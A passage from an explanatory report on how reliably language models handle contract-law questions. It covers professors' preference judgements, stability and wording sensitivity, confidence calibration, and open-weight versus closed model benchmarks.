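This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage. If the answers had been equally long, lawyers would have preferred the excellent ones about 57% of the time. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, so L may not be entirely bias. But the experiment shows that a preference for the better answer can largely disappear when the worse one is longer.

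The comparison with rubrics also depends on how the researchers defined quality. They set the intended ranking of answers through their instructions to a model, and a rubric written for other purposes may not measure the same qualities. Legal correctness was not one of the six qualities they varied. JudgmentBench therefore shows that lawyers can recognise a more thorough answer in pairwise comparisons, but not that this method helps them find legal errors.

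A bare preference also gives no reason that anyone could check, so Nagl still recommends rubrics as the default for grades that must be auditable. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) combines rubrics with preferences. Its annotators write a rubric for each question, an automatic scorer uses it to compare answers, and a person checks the result. The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which the person and the scorer agree. This makes the preferences easier to justify but probably removes many close cases.

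### From "preferred" to "accurate"

Salinas and colleagues chose to measure preference rather than accuracy because many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. They do not claim that the models knew contract law better than the professors. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga also says that two opposing arguments can both be good.

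A forced choice shows only which answer a professor preferred, so the winning answer can still be wrong. Professors had to choose even if it felt like tossing a coin. Equally good answers would pull the win rate towards 50%, so ties can't explain a rate of 75%. But a small advantage could produce that rate just as well as a large one if most professors noticed it.

The harm flags are closer to an absolute measure, but 3.53% is not an error rate, because flagging was optional and meant for answers poor enough to harm learning. A judge might leave a minor mistake unflagged, or flag a correct answer that would confuse a beginner.

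The professors' choices also merge the three dimensions. Their instructions mentioned doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, but the final choice was to rest on their overall judgement. The data record only which answer won, so the win rates can't show how much accuracy contributed.

Unlike the models, the professors also had only three minutes and were supposed to avoid research, so their answers show what they can write quickly, not everything they know. Nyarko replies that these conditions are realistic for a question after class. That makes the comparison useful for deciding which answer would help a student more, but it doesn't make it a fair test of knowledge. The result barely changed when the researchers excluded the 14 of 153 answers on subjects that professors didn't teach or had needed to research, so unfamiliar topics explain little of it.

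The professors also judged the answers quickly, at about 45 seconds per comparison in trial runs, and each made 150 to 200 comparisons. Forty-five seconds is probably enough time to notice a false rule about counter-offers, but perhaps not a wrong detail in an unfamiliar case. Nyarko says that no professor reported being able to identify the AI answers, and that any bias against AI was too weak to change the result.

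The answers were also short. Answer A, at about 100 words, would fit within the limits, so a short answer can contain several steps of reasoning. But the format does not test whether a model can keep a ten-page memo consistent or find the relevant facts in a large file.

All the questions came from teachers using one casebook, and most concern standard first-year doctrine, which many textbooks explain. The 16 volunteers were also more likely to teach at the 14 highest-ranked law schools than the 60 invited professors as a whole (38% compared with 22%). Nyarko expects the results to extend to other subjects because the models' advantage was similar across all four types of question. But all four types were about contracts, and Nyarko acknowledges that models did less well in a differently designed study of intellectual property law by a colleague, Lisa Ouellette.

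The study also does not measure whether students learn more from the preferred answers. Nyarko proposes comparing classes with and without AI tutors. Some evidence from outside law suggests that experts' preferences match students' reactions. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and found that students disputed fewer answers from the tutors whose practice problems experts preferred. But students may have disputed answers that were correct.

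We can still infer something about accuracy. The professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer, and the models' advantage was about as large on these as on the rest. If the models had often misstated basic contract law, experts would probably have rejected many of their answers. To test whether the models were more accurate than the professors, researchers could have the same judges mark each answer to those 24 questions as right or wrong before choosing between the answers.

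## Reliability across runs, wordings and cases

Most scores summarise answers that a model gave once to a fixed set of questions in a fixed wording. A student who asks Gemini one of the professors' 40 questions may get a different answer from the one the professors preferred. An average score does not show how much the answers vary from run to run, or whether the mistakes are spread evenly or fall on the same few questions every time.

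### From an average score to a single answer

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering the question about Ana and Ben correctly on each run. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes independence for repeated calls that each start from an empty context. Independence is less plausible within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers.

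A benchmark score of 90% is an average over many questions, so very different patterns of right and wrong answers can produce it.

| Pattern behind an average of 90% | Questions answered correctly five times in a row |
|---|---|
| Every question has a 90% chance of a right answer | 59% |
| The model always gets 80% of questions right and guesses between two answers on the rest | 81% |
| The model always gets 90% of questions right and always gets the rest wrong | 90% |

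In the second pattern, a user could find the doubtful questions by asking each one several times, but in the third, repeated asking would not reveal them.

The same arithmetic applies within one answer. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of five elements right, such as offer, acceptance, consideration, intention and certainty, its chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This again assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because the elements are connected. A model that misreads Ana's letter may go wrong on both offer and acceptance. If the errors always occurred together, the figure would be 95%, and if no answer contained more than one error, it would be 75%. A model that scores 95% on each element could therefore write a flawed analysis in up to a quarter of cases, even if some of those analyses reach the right conclusion, as Answer B does.

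### Stability, robustness, calibration and agreement

Researchers test reliability in several ways, and a system can do well on one test and badly on another.

| Property | Meaning | How to test it with contract problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The answer stays the same when the question is repeated word for word | Ask about Ana and Ben 20 times, each time in a new conversation |
| Robustness to rewording | The answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Change the names, or ask "Is Ana bound?" instead of "Do they have a contract?" |
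| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the system is right | Collect many answers given with 90% confidence and count the correct ones |
| Agreement between models | Different models give the same answer | Put the same question to several models |

Of the four, only calibration requires an answer key, so a model can score perfectly on the other three even if every answer is wrong. A model that has learned the false rule in Answer C might answer "no contract" on every run and for every wording. Other models trained on the same misleading texts might give the same answer.

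### Asking the same question 20 times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested stability on 500 hard questions drawn from US federal courts of appeals cases in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It was told to make the two sides equally strong and to change the names. The models being tested then had to reason step by step and say which party should win.

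Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This should make the output as repeatable as possible, but the answers still varied.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
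| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies do not publish enough detail to establish why answers to the same question vary between runs. One possible cause is that computers round the results of long calculations. A busy service may add the numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. The reasoning model o1, whose temperature users could not change, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions it attempted.

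The first column makes the models look more erratic than they were, because one differing answer out of 20 is enough to count a question as unstable. If a model gives its less common answer only 5% of the time, that answer will appear at least once in 20 runs on 64% of questions. GPT-4o and Gemini had many unstable questions on which nearly all the answers agreed.

A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one free-speech case, all three models sometimes found a restriction on advertising no broader than necessary and sometimes found it broader than necessary. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly says that if a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of the answers from different models may be viable.

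The closeness of the cases explains only part of the instability. If it were the main cause, the three models should have been unstable on mostly the same questions, but the correlations between their stability were only 0.12 to 0.18. Only 24 questions produced conflicting answers from each of the three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Even when both answers are defensible, two clients with identical problems could receive opposite advice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh, since the models gave reasons and the prompt forced them to choose a winner. A lawyer would tell the client that the case could go either way, and a model might have too if the prompt had allowed it.

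The results also show that stability is a poor guide to accuracy, measured here as agreement with the court's decision. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, yet only 52.9% of its answers matched the court's decision. These figures imply that Claude sided against the court all 20 times on at least 185 questions. Those answers are not necessarily errors, because a dissenting judge had taken the same side.

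These were leading models in 2024, and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the rates would probably be much lower for a current model on a routine formation problem. Output is also harder to keep stable when it is longer than a verdict. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to list the legal issues in 50 tax judgments twice. The two runs gave the same issues for 30 judgments, but for the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run.

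### Stable and wrong

A newer experiment separates stability from correctness more clearly because its questions have an answer key. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and Jev, a cheaper system that chooses among fixed options, on the contracts and statements from ContractNLI. Each statement could be labelled as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it.

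For each of 30 contracts, the researchers picked one statement and asked the model to label it using four versions of the prompt. One version contained only that statement. The other three contained all 17 statements about the contract and asked the model to label only the chosen one, all 17 with the chosen one first, or all 17 with the chosen one last. The correct label for the chosen statement is the same in all four versions. The researchers ran each version three times, which gave 12 answers per statement.

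| Model | Average accuracy | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Varying or unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.7% | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.3% | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 79.2% | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 22 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average accuracy of all ten systems, but it and Jev were the most consistent, each giving the same answer every time on 28 of the 30 statements. Jev was dependably right on five more statements than Qwen, although their average accuracy was almost the same.

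An unchanged average can also hide changed answers. When the small Qwen 3.5 4B was given all 17 statements instead of one, it still got 68 of 90 answers right, but nine answers changed. Four went from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong label to another. Zhang and colleagues found such offsetting changes in 22 of their 30 comparisons. Some of the changes were ordinary variation between runs, since all six statements behind Qwen's nine changes also produced varying answers when the prompt stayed the same.

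To separate random variation from the effect of changing the prompt, the researchers gave four of the systems 12 identical prompts per statement and 12 that varied as before. With identical prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on all 30 statements, though on five of them that answer was wrong. With varied prompts, it gave the same answer every time on only 27 statements. Its average accuracy was 83.3% in both conditions. Repeating identical prompts alone would not have revealed its sensitivity to the form of the request.

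Zhang and colleagues then put one statement from each of the remaining 93 contracts to the same four systems, again with varied prompts.

| System | Same answer all 12 times | Share of those answers that were right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 88.9% | 80.0% |

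Unanimous answers were right more often than answers in general, so repeating a question helps identify the safer ones. But the system whose answers were most often unanimous had the lowest accuracy on those answers.

Taking a majority vote over three differently framed prompts changed accuracy on the 93 statements by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right on every statement, the majority of three would be right about 90% of the time, but the systems repeatedly got the same statements wrong. Statements on which a system gave the same wrong label 12 times accounted for 42% of Claude's errors and 74% of Jev's, and voting cannot correct those errors.

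Accuracy also varied by kind of case, which the averages don't show. Jev scored 92% and Claude 66% when the contract contradicted the statement, but Jev scored 60% and Claude 85% when the contract did not mention the matter. Only 13 of the 93 statements were contradictions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a firm looking for clauses that break its standard terms might reasonably prefer Jev despite its lower average.

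All these results depend on ContractNLI's labels being correct. Wang and colleagues changed many of those labels, so some of the persistent errors may be disagreements about what counts as support.

### Rewording the question

Suppose a contractor has insurance for claims that arise from "landscaping" and installs an in-ground trampoline, on which a child is later hurt. Whether the policy covers the claim may depend on whether installing the trampoline counts as landscaping. In the American case behind this example, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means, because he thought their training on vast amounts of everyday text might make them a useful guide.

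Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea with 138 insurance disputes, each in nine wordings. Some changes were tiny, such as ending the question with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or reversing the order of two options. The 15 models, all but one open-weight, often changed their answers with the wording. Their judgements correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who read the same disputes, and for some models only in certain wordings. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could exploit this, for instance by trying wordings until a model gives the desired answer.

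Some of the nine wordings would confuse many people, such as the one asking whether they disagree that John is not covered. The human participants answered a plain question about coverage, so there is no human benchmark for the harder versions. The researchers also took each model's judgement from the probability of "yes" or "no" as its first word, so the models could not reason before answering. The results are therefore stronger evidence against quick yes-or-no queries like the judge's than against a model that works through the policy first.

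Smaller changes to a fuller legal question can also change a model's verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on questions of European human rights law. Rewording the questions without changing the facts or the legal authority changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. Each model answered about 30 questions, so this is four to seven verdicts. In a separate test, adding an instruction to the prompt to reach a particular verdict changed 18.5% to 41.4% of verdicts.

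In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose two scores: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, and the share it gets right in at least one. The gap between them shows how often success depends on the phrasing. Suppose a model answers ten contract problems in five wordings each. It gets six right in every wording, two in only some and two in none, so its scores are 60% and 80%. In the paper's tests on factual and mathematical questions, rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. These figures may not hold for law, but the two scores would work equally well there.

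### Confidence in legal answers

If a system makes the same mistake consistently, repeating or rewording the question will not expose it. A confidence rating might, but to be useful it should match the actual rate of success and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, measure the match with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size:

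ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model answers 100 contract questions. It is 95% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 of them (65%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence ratings don't help a lawyer decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence has a perfect ECE of zero. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A coin flip would score 0.5, and so would the model that always reports 74%.

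Six open-weight reasoning models answered 21,167 questions from LegalBench and rated their own confidence. The ratings had an average AUROC of 0.604 and, on average, identified only about a fifth of the wrong answers as probably wrong. The smallest model, with about 4 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.497, which is no better than chance.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained more than a dozen programs to predict from a model's reasoning or internal calculations whether its answer was right. On the legal questions, the best program reached an AUROC of 0.610, hardly better than asking the model. Its ECE was fairly good at 0.083, so it could estimate roughly how often the models were right, but it was poor at picking out their mistakes.

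A separate language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended answers, so grading errors may have lowered the scores. The tested models had at most 33 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at judging their own answers, but greater accuracy does not guarantee this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 questions outside law and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The high-confidence errors that John and colleagues found in their Indian cases suggest a similar risk in contract law.

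### Turning clauses into a program

Some contract work applies the same clause thousands of times, for example to calculate freight charges. To make the results repeatable, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, use a language model to interpret the contract only once, translating its clauses into a graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas. For each invoice or shipment, a small language model selects the relevant clauses and passes the facts to an ordinary program, which does the calculation. The program always produces the same result from the same clauses and facts.

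Sójka and Kowalczyk tested the system on 400 simulated transactions under four commercial agreements, and it got 99.5% right. The best model working directly from the contract text, GPT-5.2 with a medium level of reasoning, got 82.8%. The difference was largest on a transport contract with 76 possible decision states, where the scores were 98% and 46%. The models that read the contract each time rarely made arithmetic mistakes. Most of their errors came from using the wrong input, such as applying the rate for one weight class to a shipment in another.

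Both of the system's errors came from the small language model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. So only the calculation is guaranteed to be repeatable. Translating the contract only once also means that any misreading will recur on every invoice, though people can inspect the graph and correct the mistake in one place.

Both authors work for Delos AI, which runs the system commercially for more than 150 agreements, and the test contracts are confidential. Lawyers and other experts supplied the interpretation behind the answer key, and the team built the key separately from the graph, but an outside group would still need to repeat the test on other contracts before anyone could rely on the 99.5%. The method works only for clauses that can be reduced to definite conditions and numbers. It could not determine how Ana should have read Ben's question, though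 it could calculate his instalments if she had agreed to them.

### Whether to break a contract

Suppose Ana has agreed to paint Ben's house for $5,000, and a developer then offers her $8,000 for a job in the same week. If she breaks the contract, Ben would have to pay another painter $6,000, and Ana would owe him the extra $1,000. She would still have $7,000 instead of $5,000, and Ben would get his house painted at the agreed cost. Economists call this an efficient breach. Should a model advise her to break the contract?

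Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five AI systems on whether to breach a contract. On identical facts, the share of answers recommending breach ranged from 3.9% to 100%. Rizner's summary of the same title identifies the two extremes as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended breach 71.3% of the time.

Every model correctly calculated that breach would pay above about $2,001, so a mistake in arithmetic cannot explain the gap. Neither extreme contradicts a settled legal rule. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, and Richard Posner later defended a similar view. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that money cannot repair. Because there is no agreed answer, a test of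 accuracy cannot mark either extreme wrong, though it could still penalise a model that misstated the damages Ana would owe.

Rizner suggests that the models may have different normative guardrails, which would make the gap a difference in values. But their advice also depended on the prompt. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5 stayed at 100%. Adding a clause to the contract that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate by 8.9 points on average. People in earlier experiments by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan were also more willing to break a contract that named a price for doing so.

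The attorney prompt would bring Claude to about 28%, which is still about 72 points below GPT-5. This one change of role can therefore explain only about a quarter of the gap, and a lasting difference between the models seems the better explanation for most of the rest. That difference may be in how the models interpret the question rather than in their values, since "Should she break the contract?" can mean "Would she be better off?" or "Would it be right?" The large number of decisions does not show which it is, because they are all variations on one kind of problem.

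The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, by contrast, agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but matched the courts only about half the time. The summaries may have leaned towards one side, or similar training may have given the models similar tendencies. Either way, agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, and the disagreement over breach is weak evidence that any of the models is wrong.

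Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice on several systems. The advice is sensible, even though Rizner works for Filevine, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and the study is a Filevine working paper. Researchers could investigate the cause of the gap by asking the models separately what Ana would owe, whether breach would pay and whether she should breach, with each question worded in several ways. If the models agreed on the first two questions but still differed on the third, the most likely explanation would be a difference in values.

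## Open-weight and closed models compared

A law firm that has tested a model's reliability needs that same model to remain available. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it unchanged. Open weights can also help a firm protect confidential documents and control its costs. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much accuracy, if any, lawyers give up by choosing an open-weight model.

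### Confidentiality, cost and control

Lawyers have a strict duty to keep clients' information confidential. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes firms wary of sending contracts to outside servers and interested in models they can run themselves. *Breaking Bureaucracy* describes the same concern among government inspectors, whose files are confidential. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, also lists control over sensitive texts as an advantage of open weights.

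A firm gets this protection only if it runs the model on machines it controls, which is hard with the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the open-weight model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters would fill about 30 graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports that most users are unlikely to run the model themselves. Many will rent access instead. Willison (2026) counted seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. A lawyer who uses one of these companies still sends the client's documents to an outsider, but can choose which one.

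Running a model locally does not always save money. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 could answer 4,128 questions about 102 contracts for about $50. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, estimates that renting one 48 GB card around the clock costs about $1,360 a month, or about 27 times as much as that test. Local models are cheaper only for firms that use them heavily or already own the hardware.

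Open-weight models have a clearer advantage when tests need to be repeated. Vaddi (2026) warns in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* that companies may update the models behind their services without notice. A stored copy of a model's parameters doesn't change, although the model's answers can still vary. Shin ran the same model on the same Japanese exam paper four times, and the scores differed by 10 to 16 points out of 175.

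### Leaderboards

Vals AI runs LegalBench, the benchmark built by Guha and colleagues, on new models as they are released. Its latest table, dated 13 October 2026, was still current in early December. These are the leading closed models, one from each of four developers, and four of the best open-weight models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Price |
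|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 88.56% | 10 / 50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 88.30% | 2 / 10 |
| Wonder Full | Closed | 87.42% | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 86.97% | 4 / 20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 86.21% | 3 / 15 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open-weight | 85.42% | 0.30 / 1.20 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 84.84% | 1.40 / 4.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 84.74% | 0.95 / 4 |

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, is 2.35 percentage points behind the leader and ahead of many closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The gap in time is about eight months. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scored 87.03%, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters in July 2026. The table does not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

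GLM Legal scored 86.23%, just above Kimi K3, but it is probably not open-weight. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) lists what seems to be the same model as available only through its developer's service.

The open-weight MiniMax-M3 costs about a thirtieth as much per input token as the closed Claude Fable 5 and scores three points lower. But open-weight models are not always cheaper. The closed Gemini 4 Argon costs less than the open-weight Kimi K3 and is more accurate.

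In 2024, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came first in Vals AI's *ContractLaw Benchmark* with 75.2%, ahead of the closed Claude 3 Opus. The models had to find a clause, decide whether it met a firm's standard, or rewrite it to meet that standard. In one rewriting task, a non-disclosure agreement had to end after three years or when the parties signed a final deal, whichever came first. Llama included both conditions, but Claude 3 Opus copied the standard text and left out the second.

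The gap is wider in some other tests. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a tool for searching the statutes and had them answer questions from Thai court decisions. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 and the best open-weight model 6.39. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), closed models averaged 80.4% and open-weight ones 71.6%, although GLM 5.2 and GLM 4.6 scored close to the closed group. Open-weight models may contain less information about the law of smaller jurisdictions. LegalBench may also hide differences because so many of its questions offer only two answers.

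The order changes again on longer work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, in which models work through files and produce documents. A task counts as completed only if the result meets every criterion. On 30 October, the closed Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1%, followed by Muse Spark Open, whose name suggests it is open-weight, with 25.0%. The open-weight GLM 5.3 (14.6%) and Kimi K3 (12.9%) also beat Claude Opus 5.5 (9.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (7.1%).

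The all-or-nothing rule makes these differences look large. Gemini met 96.3% of the individual criteria and GLM 93.7%. If a task had 35 criteria and errors were independent, Gemini would complete about 27% of tasks and GLM about 10%. GLM's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is six or seven tasks.

### ContractEval: finding clauses

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can find the clauses in a contract that bear on a particular risk, a job that firms often give to junior staff. The contracts come from CUAD, a dataset in which trained law students marked the relevant passages. Each question concerns one of 41 topics, such as the governing law or a cap on liability. For about 70% of the questions, the right answer is "no related clause" because the contract doesn't contain one.

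The study includes four closed models and 15 open-weight entries. The 15 entries represent only eight models, because three Qwen models appear with and without reasoning, and one of them also appears in two compressed versions. None of the eight has more than 14 billion parameters.

A model gets credit for finding a clause only if its answer contains the whole marked passage. A second measure, Jaccard similarity, also penalises extra text. It divides the number of distinct tokens that the answer and the marked passage share by the number that appear in either. An answer that contains all 20 tokens of a passage plus 20 others scores 0.5.

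The precision and recall figures below are calculated from the published F1 and F2 scores. F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does. The last column is the share of existing clauses for which the model answered "no related clause".

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap | False "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (closed) | 59% | 70% | 0.644 | 0.435 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 60% | 69% | 0.641 | 0.472 | 7.1% |
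| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 45% | 62% | 0.523 | 0.458 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 38% | 71% | 0.497 | 0.506 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 59% | 49% | 0.540 | 0.391 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B without reasoning | 74% | 41% | 0.530 | 0.340 | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 44% | 0.391 | 0.446 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 31% | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.0% |

The small Qwen3 8B had a higher F1 score than both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Liu and colleagues conclude that closed models are consistently more correct. The closed models' advantage was in recall. Gemini found far more of the clauses than Qwen but raised many more false alarms. A lawyer checking a company before a purchase would probably prefer Gemini, since missing a clause is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

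Liu and colleagues describe false "no related clause" answers as a sign of "laziness" or low confidence, and praise Gemma 3 4B for never giving one. But its precision of 13% suggests that it avoids them by quoting something in response to almost every question, even though most of what it quotes is useless.

Size, reasoning and numerical precision all affected the Qwen models' F1 scores. Compression lowers precision by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the calculations less exact.

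| Qwen3 version | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.411 | 0.075 |
| 8B | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| 8B, half the memory | 0.491 | 0.307 |
| 8B, a quarter of the memory | 0.475 | 0.187 |
| 14B | 0.473 | 0.387 |

The 8B model did better than the 14B one, so a larger model was not always more accurate. Compression alone lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, but compression with reasoning lowered them by 23 to 35.

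The scoring rule may partly explain the worst of these falls. When the most compressed model used reasoning, its average overlap with the marked passages rose from 0.303 to 0.374, but the share of passages it quoted in full fell from about 35% to 13%. It apparently still found many of the right places but left out part of the text. A lawyer who can open the contract at the right page would lose much less than the F1 score suggests.

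Closed and open-weight models both did poorly on some types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of about 0.9 on governing-law clauses, but both it and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on clauses about uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property.

### Small models and older specialists

*Breaking Bureaucracy* tested ten open-weight models, all compressed to four bits, on ContractNLI's 2,091 test questions about whether a contract supports a statement. Gemma-4 26B was the most accurate of the ten, at 81.2%. Span NLI BERT, a much smaller model trained on other contracts from the same collection, scored 86.9%.

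Gemma was better than Span NLI BERT at recognising contradictions, with an F1 of 0.443 against 0.357. Contradictions are rare in the data, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. Span NLI BERT also had the advantage of learning from the same annotators' labels, including their habits in doubtful cases.

The study includes no closed models, so it cannot show whether open-weight models are less accurate. But it shows that a general-purpose model is not always the best choice for a narrow, repeated task. An inspectorate could train a specialist model if it has thousands of labelled documents, or start with Gemma if it doesn't.

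Open weights also let researchers see the probability a model gives to each possible label. An inspector could use these probabilities to decide which answers to check, but for most of the ten models, the probabilities did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Vaddi compared seven small open-weight models with two cheap closed ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tests were ContractNLI, CaseHOLD and predicting exactly which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state violated. Vaddi tested each model with five methods: a direct question, three worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and two ways of retrieving reference passages. Running each combination on three samples of questions took 405 experiments and cost $62 in total.

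GPT-4o-mini averaged 47.2% and the open-weight Qwen3-A3B 46.5%, a difference well within what chance could produce. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with some methods and Qwen3-A3B with others. Both averages are low mainly because no model scored above 6.3% on the human rights task.

| Method | Qwen3-A3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Three worked examples | 52.1% | 49.9% |
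| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Retrieval by keyword | 45.3% | 47.1% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 45.4% | 47.0% |

The open-weight model outperformed the closed one when given worked examples, but fell behind it when prompted to reason step by step. Across all nine models, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on ContractNLI by 8.5 points and lowered it on CaseHOLD by 16. Vaddi allowed only 512 tokens for these answers, so some models may have run out of space before choosing an option.

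GPT-4o-mini was a budget model from 2024, so the result does not mean that small open-weight models match the best closed ones. Qwen3-A3B is also larger than Vaddi's description suggests. It uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fast, but a firm would need enough memory for all 30 billion.

### Predicting hidden contract terms

When a contract does not cover what has happened, a court may have to supply the missing term. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested how much the rest of a contract reveals about such a term. Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one dispute, a show had been cancelled because the artist was injured, and readers had to work out whether the booking agency was still entitled to its commission. Readers chose among four answers, so guessing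 would be right 25% of the time.

The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 77 law students did slightly better. The 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time, but the difference between them and the lay readers could be due to chance. Six language models averaged 88.3%.

GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, scored lowest of the six at 70%. Qwen 3.6 was next with 82%, and the other four, all closed, scored between 88% and 100%. Arbel and Hoffman don't specify which Qwen 3.6 model they tested, and the family has both open-weight and closed versions.

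However, three contracts are too few to rank models. A model that always got two of them right and nearly always failed on the third would score about 70%. In a second test with 119 recent business contracts, all six models scored between 84% and 92%. The large gap in the first test is therefore better evidence about those three contracts than about the effect of open weights.

The models also relied heavily on what such contracts usually say. On the original three, they were right 68% of the time when they saw only the contract's title. On the 119, they scored 93.6% when the hidden clause followed the usual rule and 59.8% when it did not. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and their errors were correlated (an average of 0.54 between pairs of models). A firm that checks a closed model's answer with an open-weight one therefore gets weaker confirmation than it would from two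 independent opinions.

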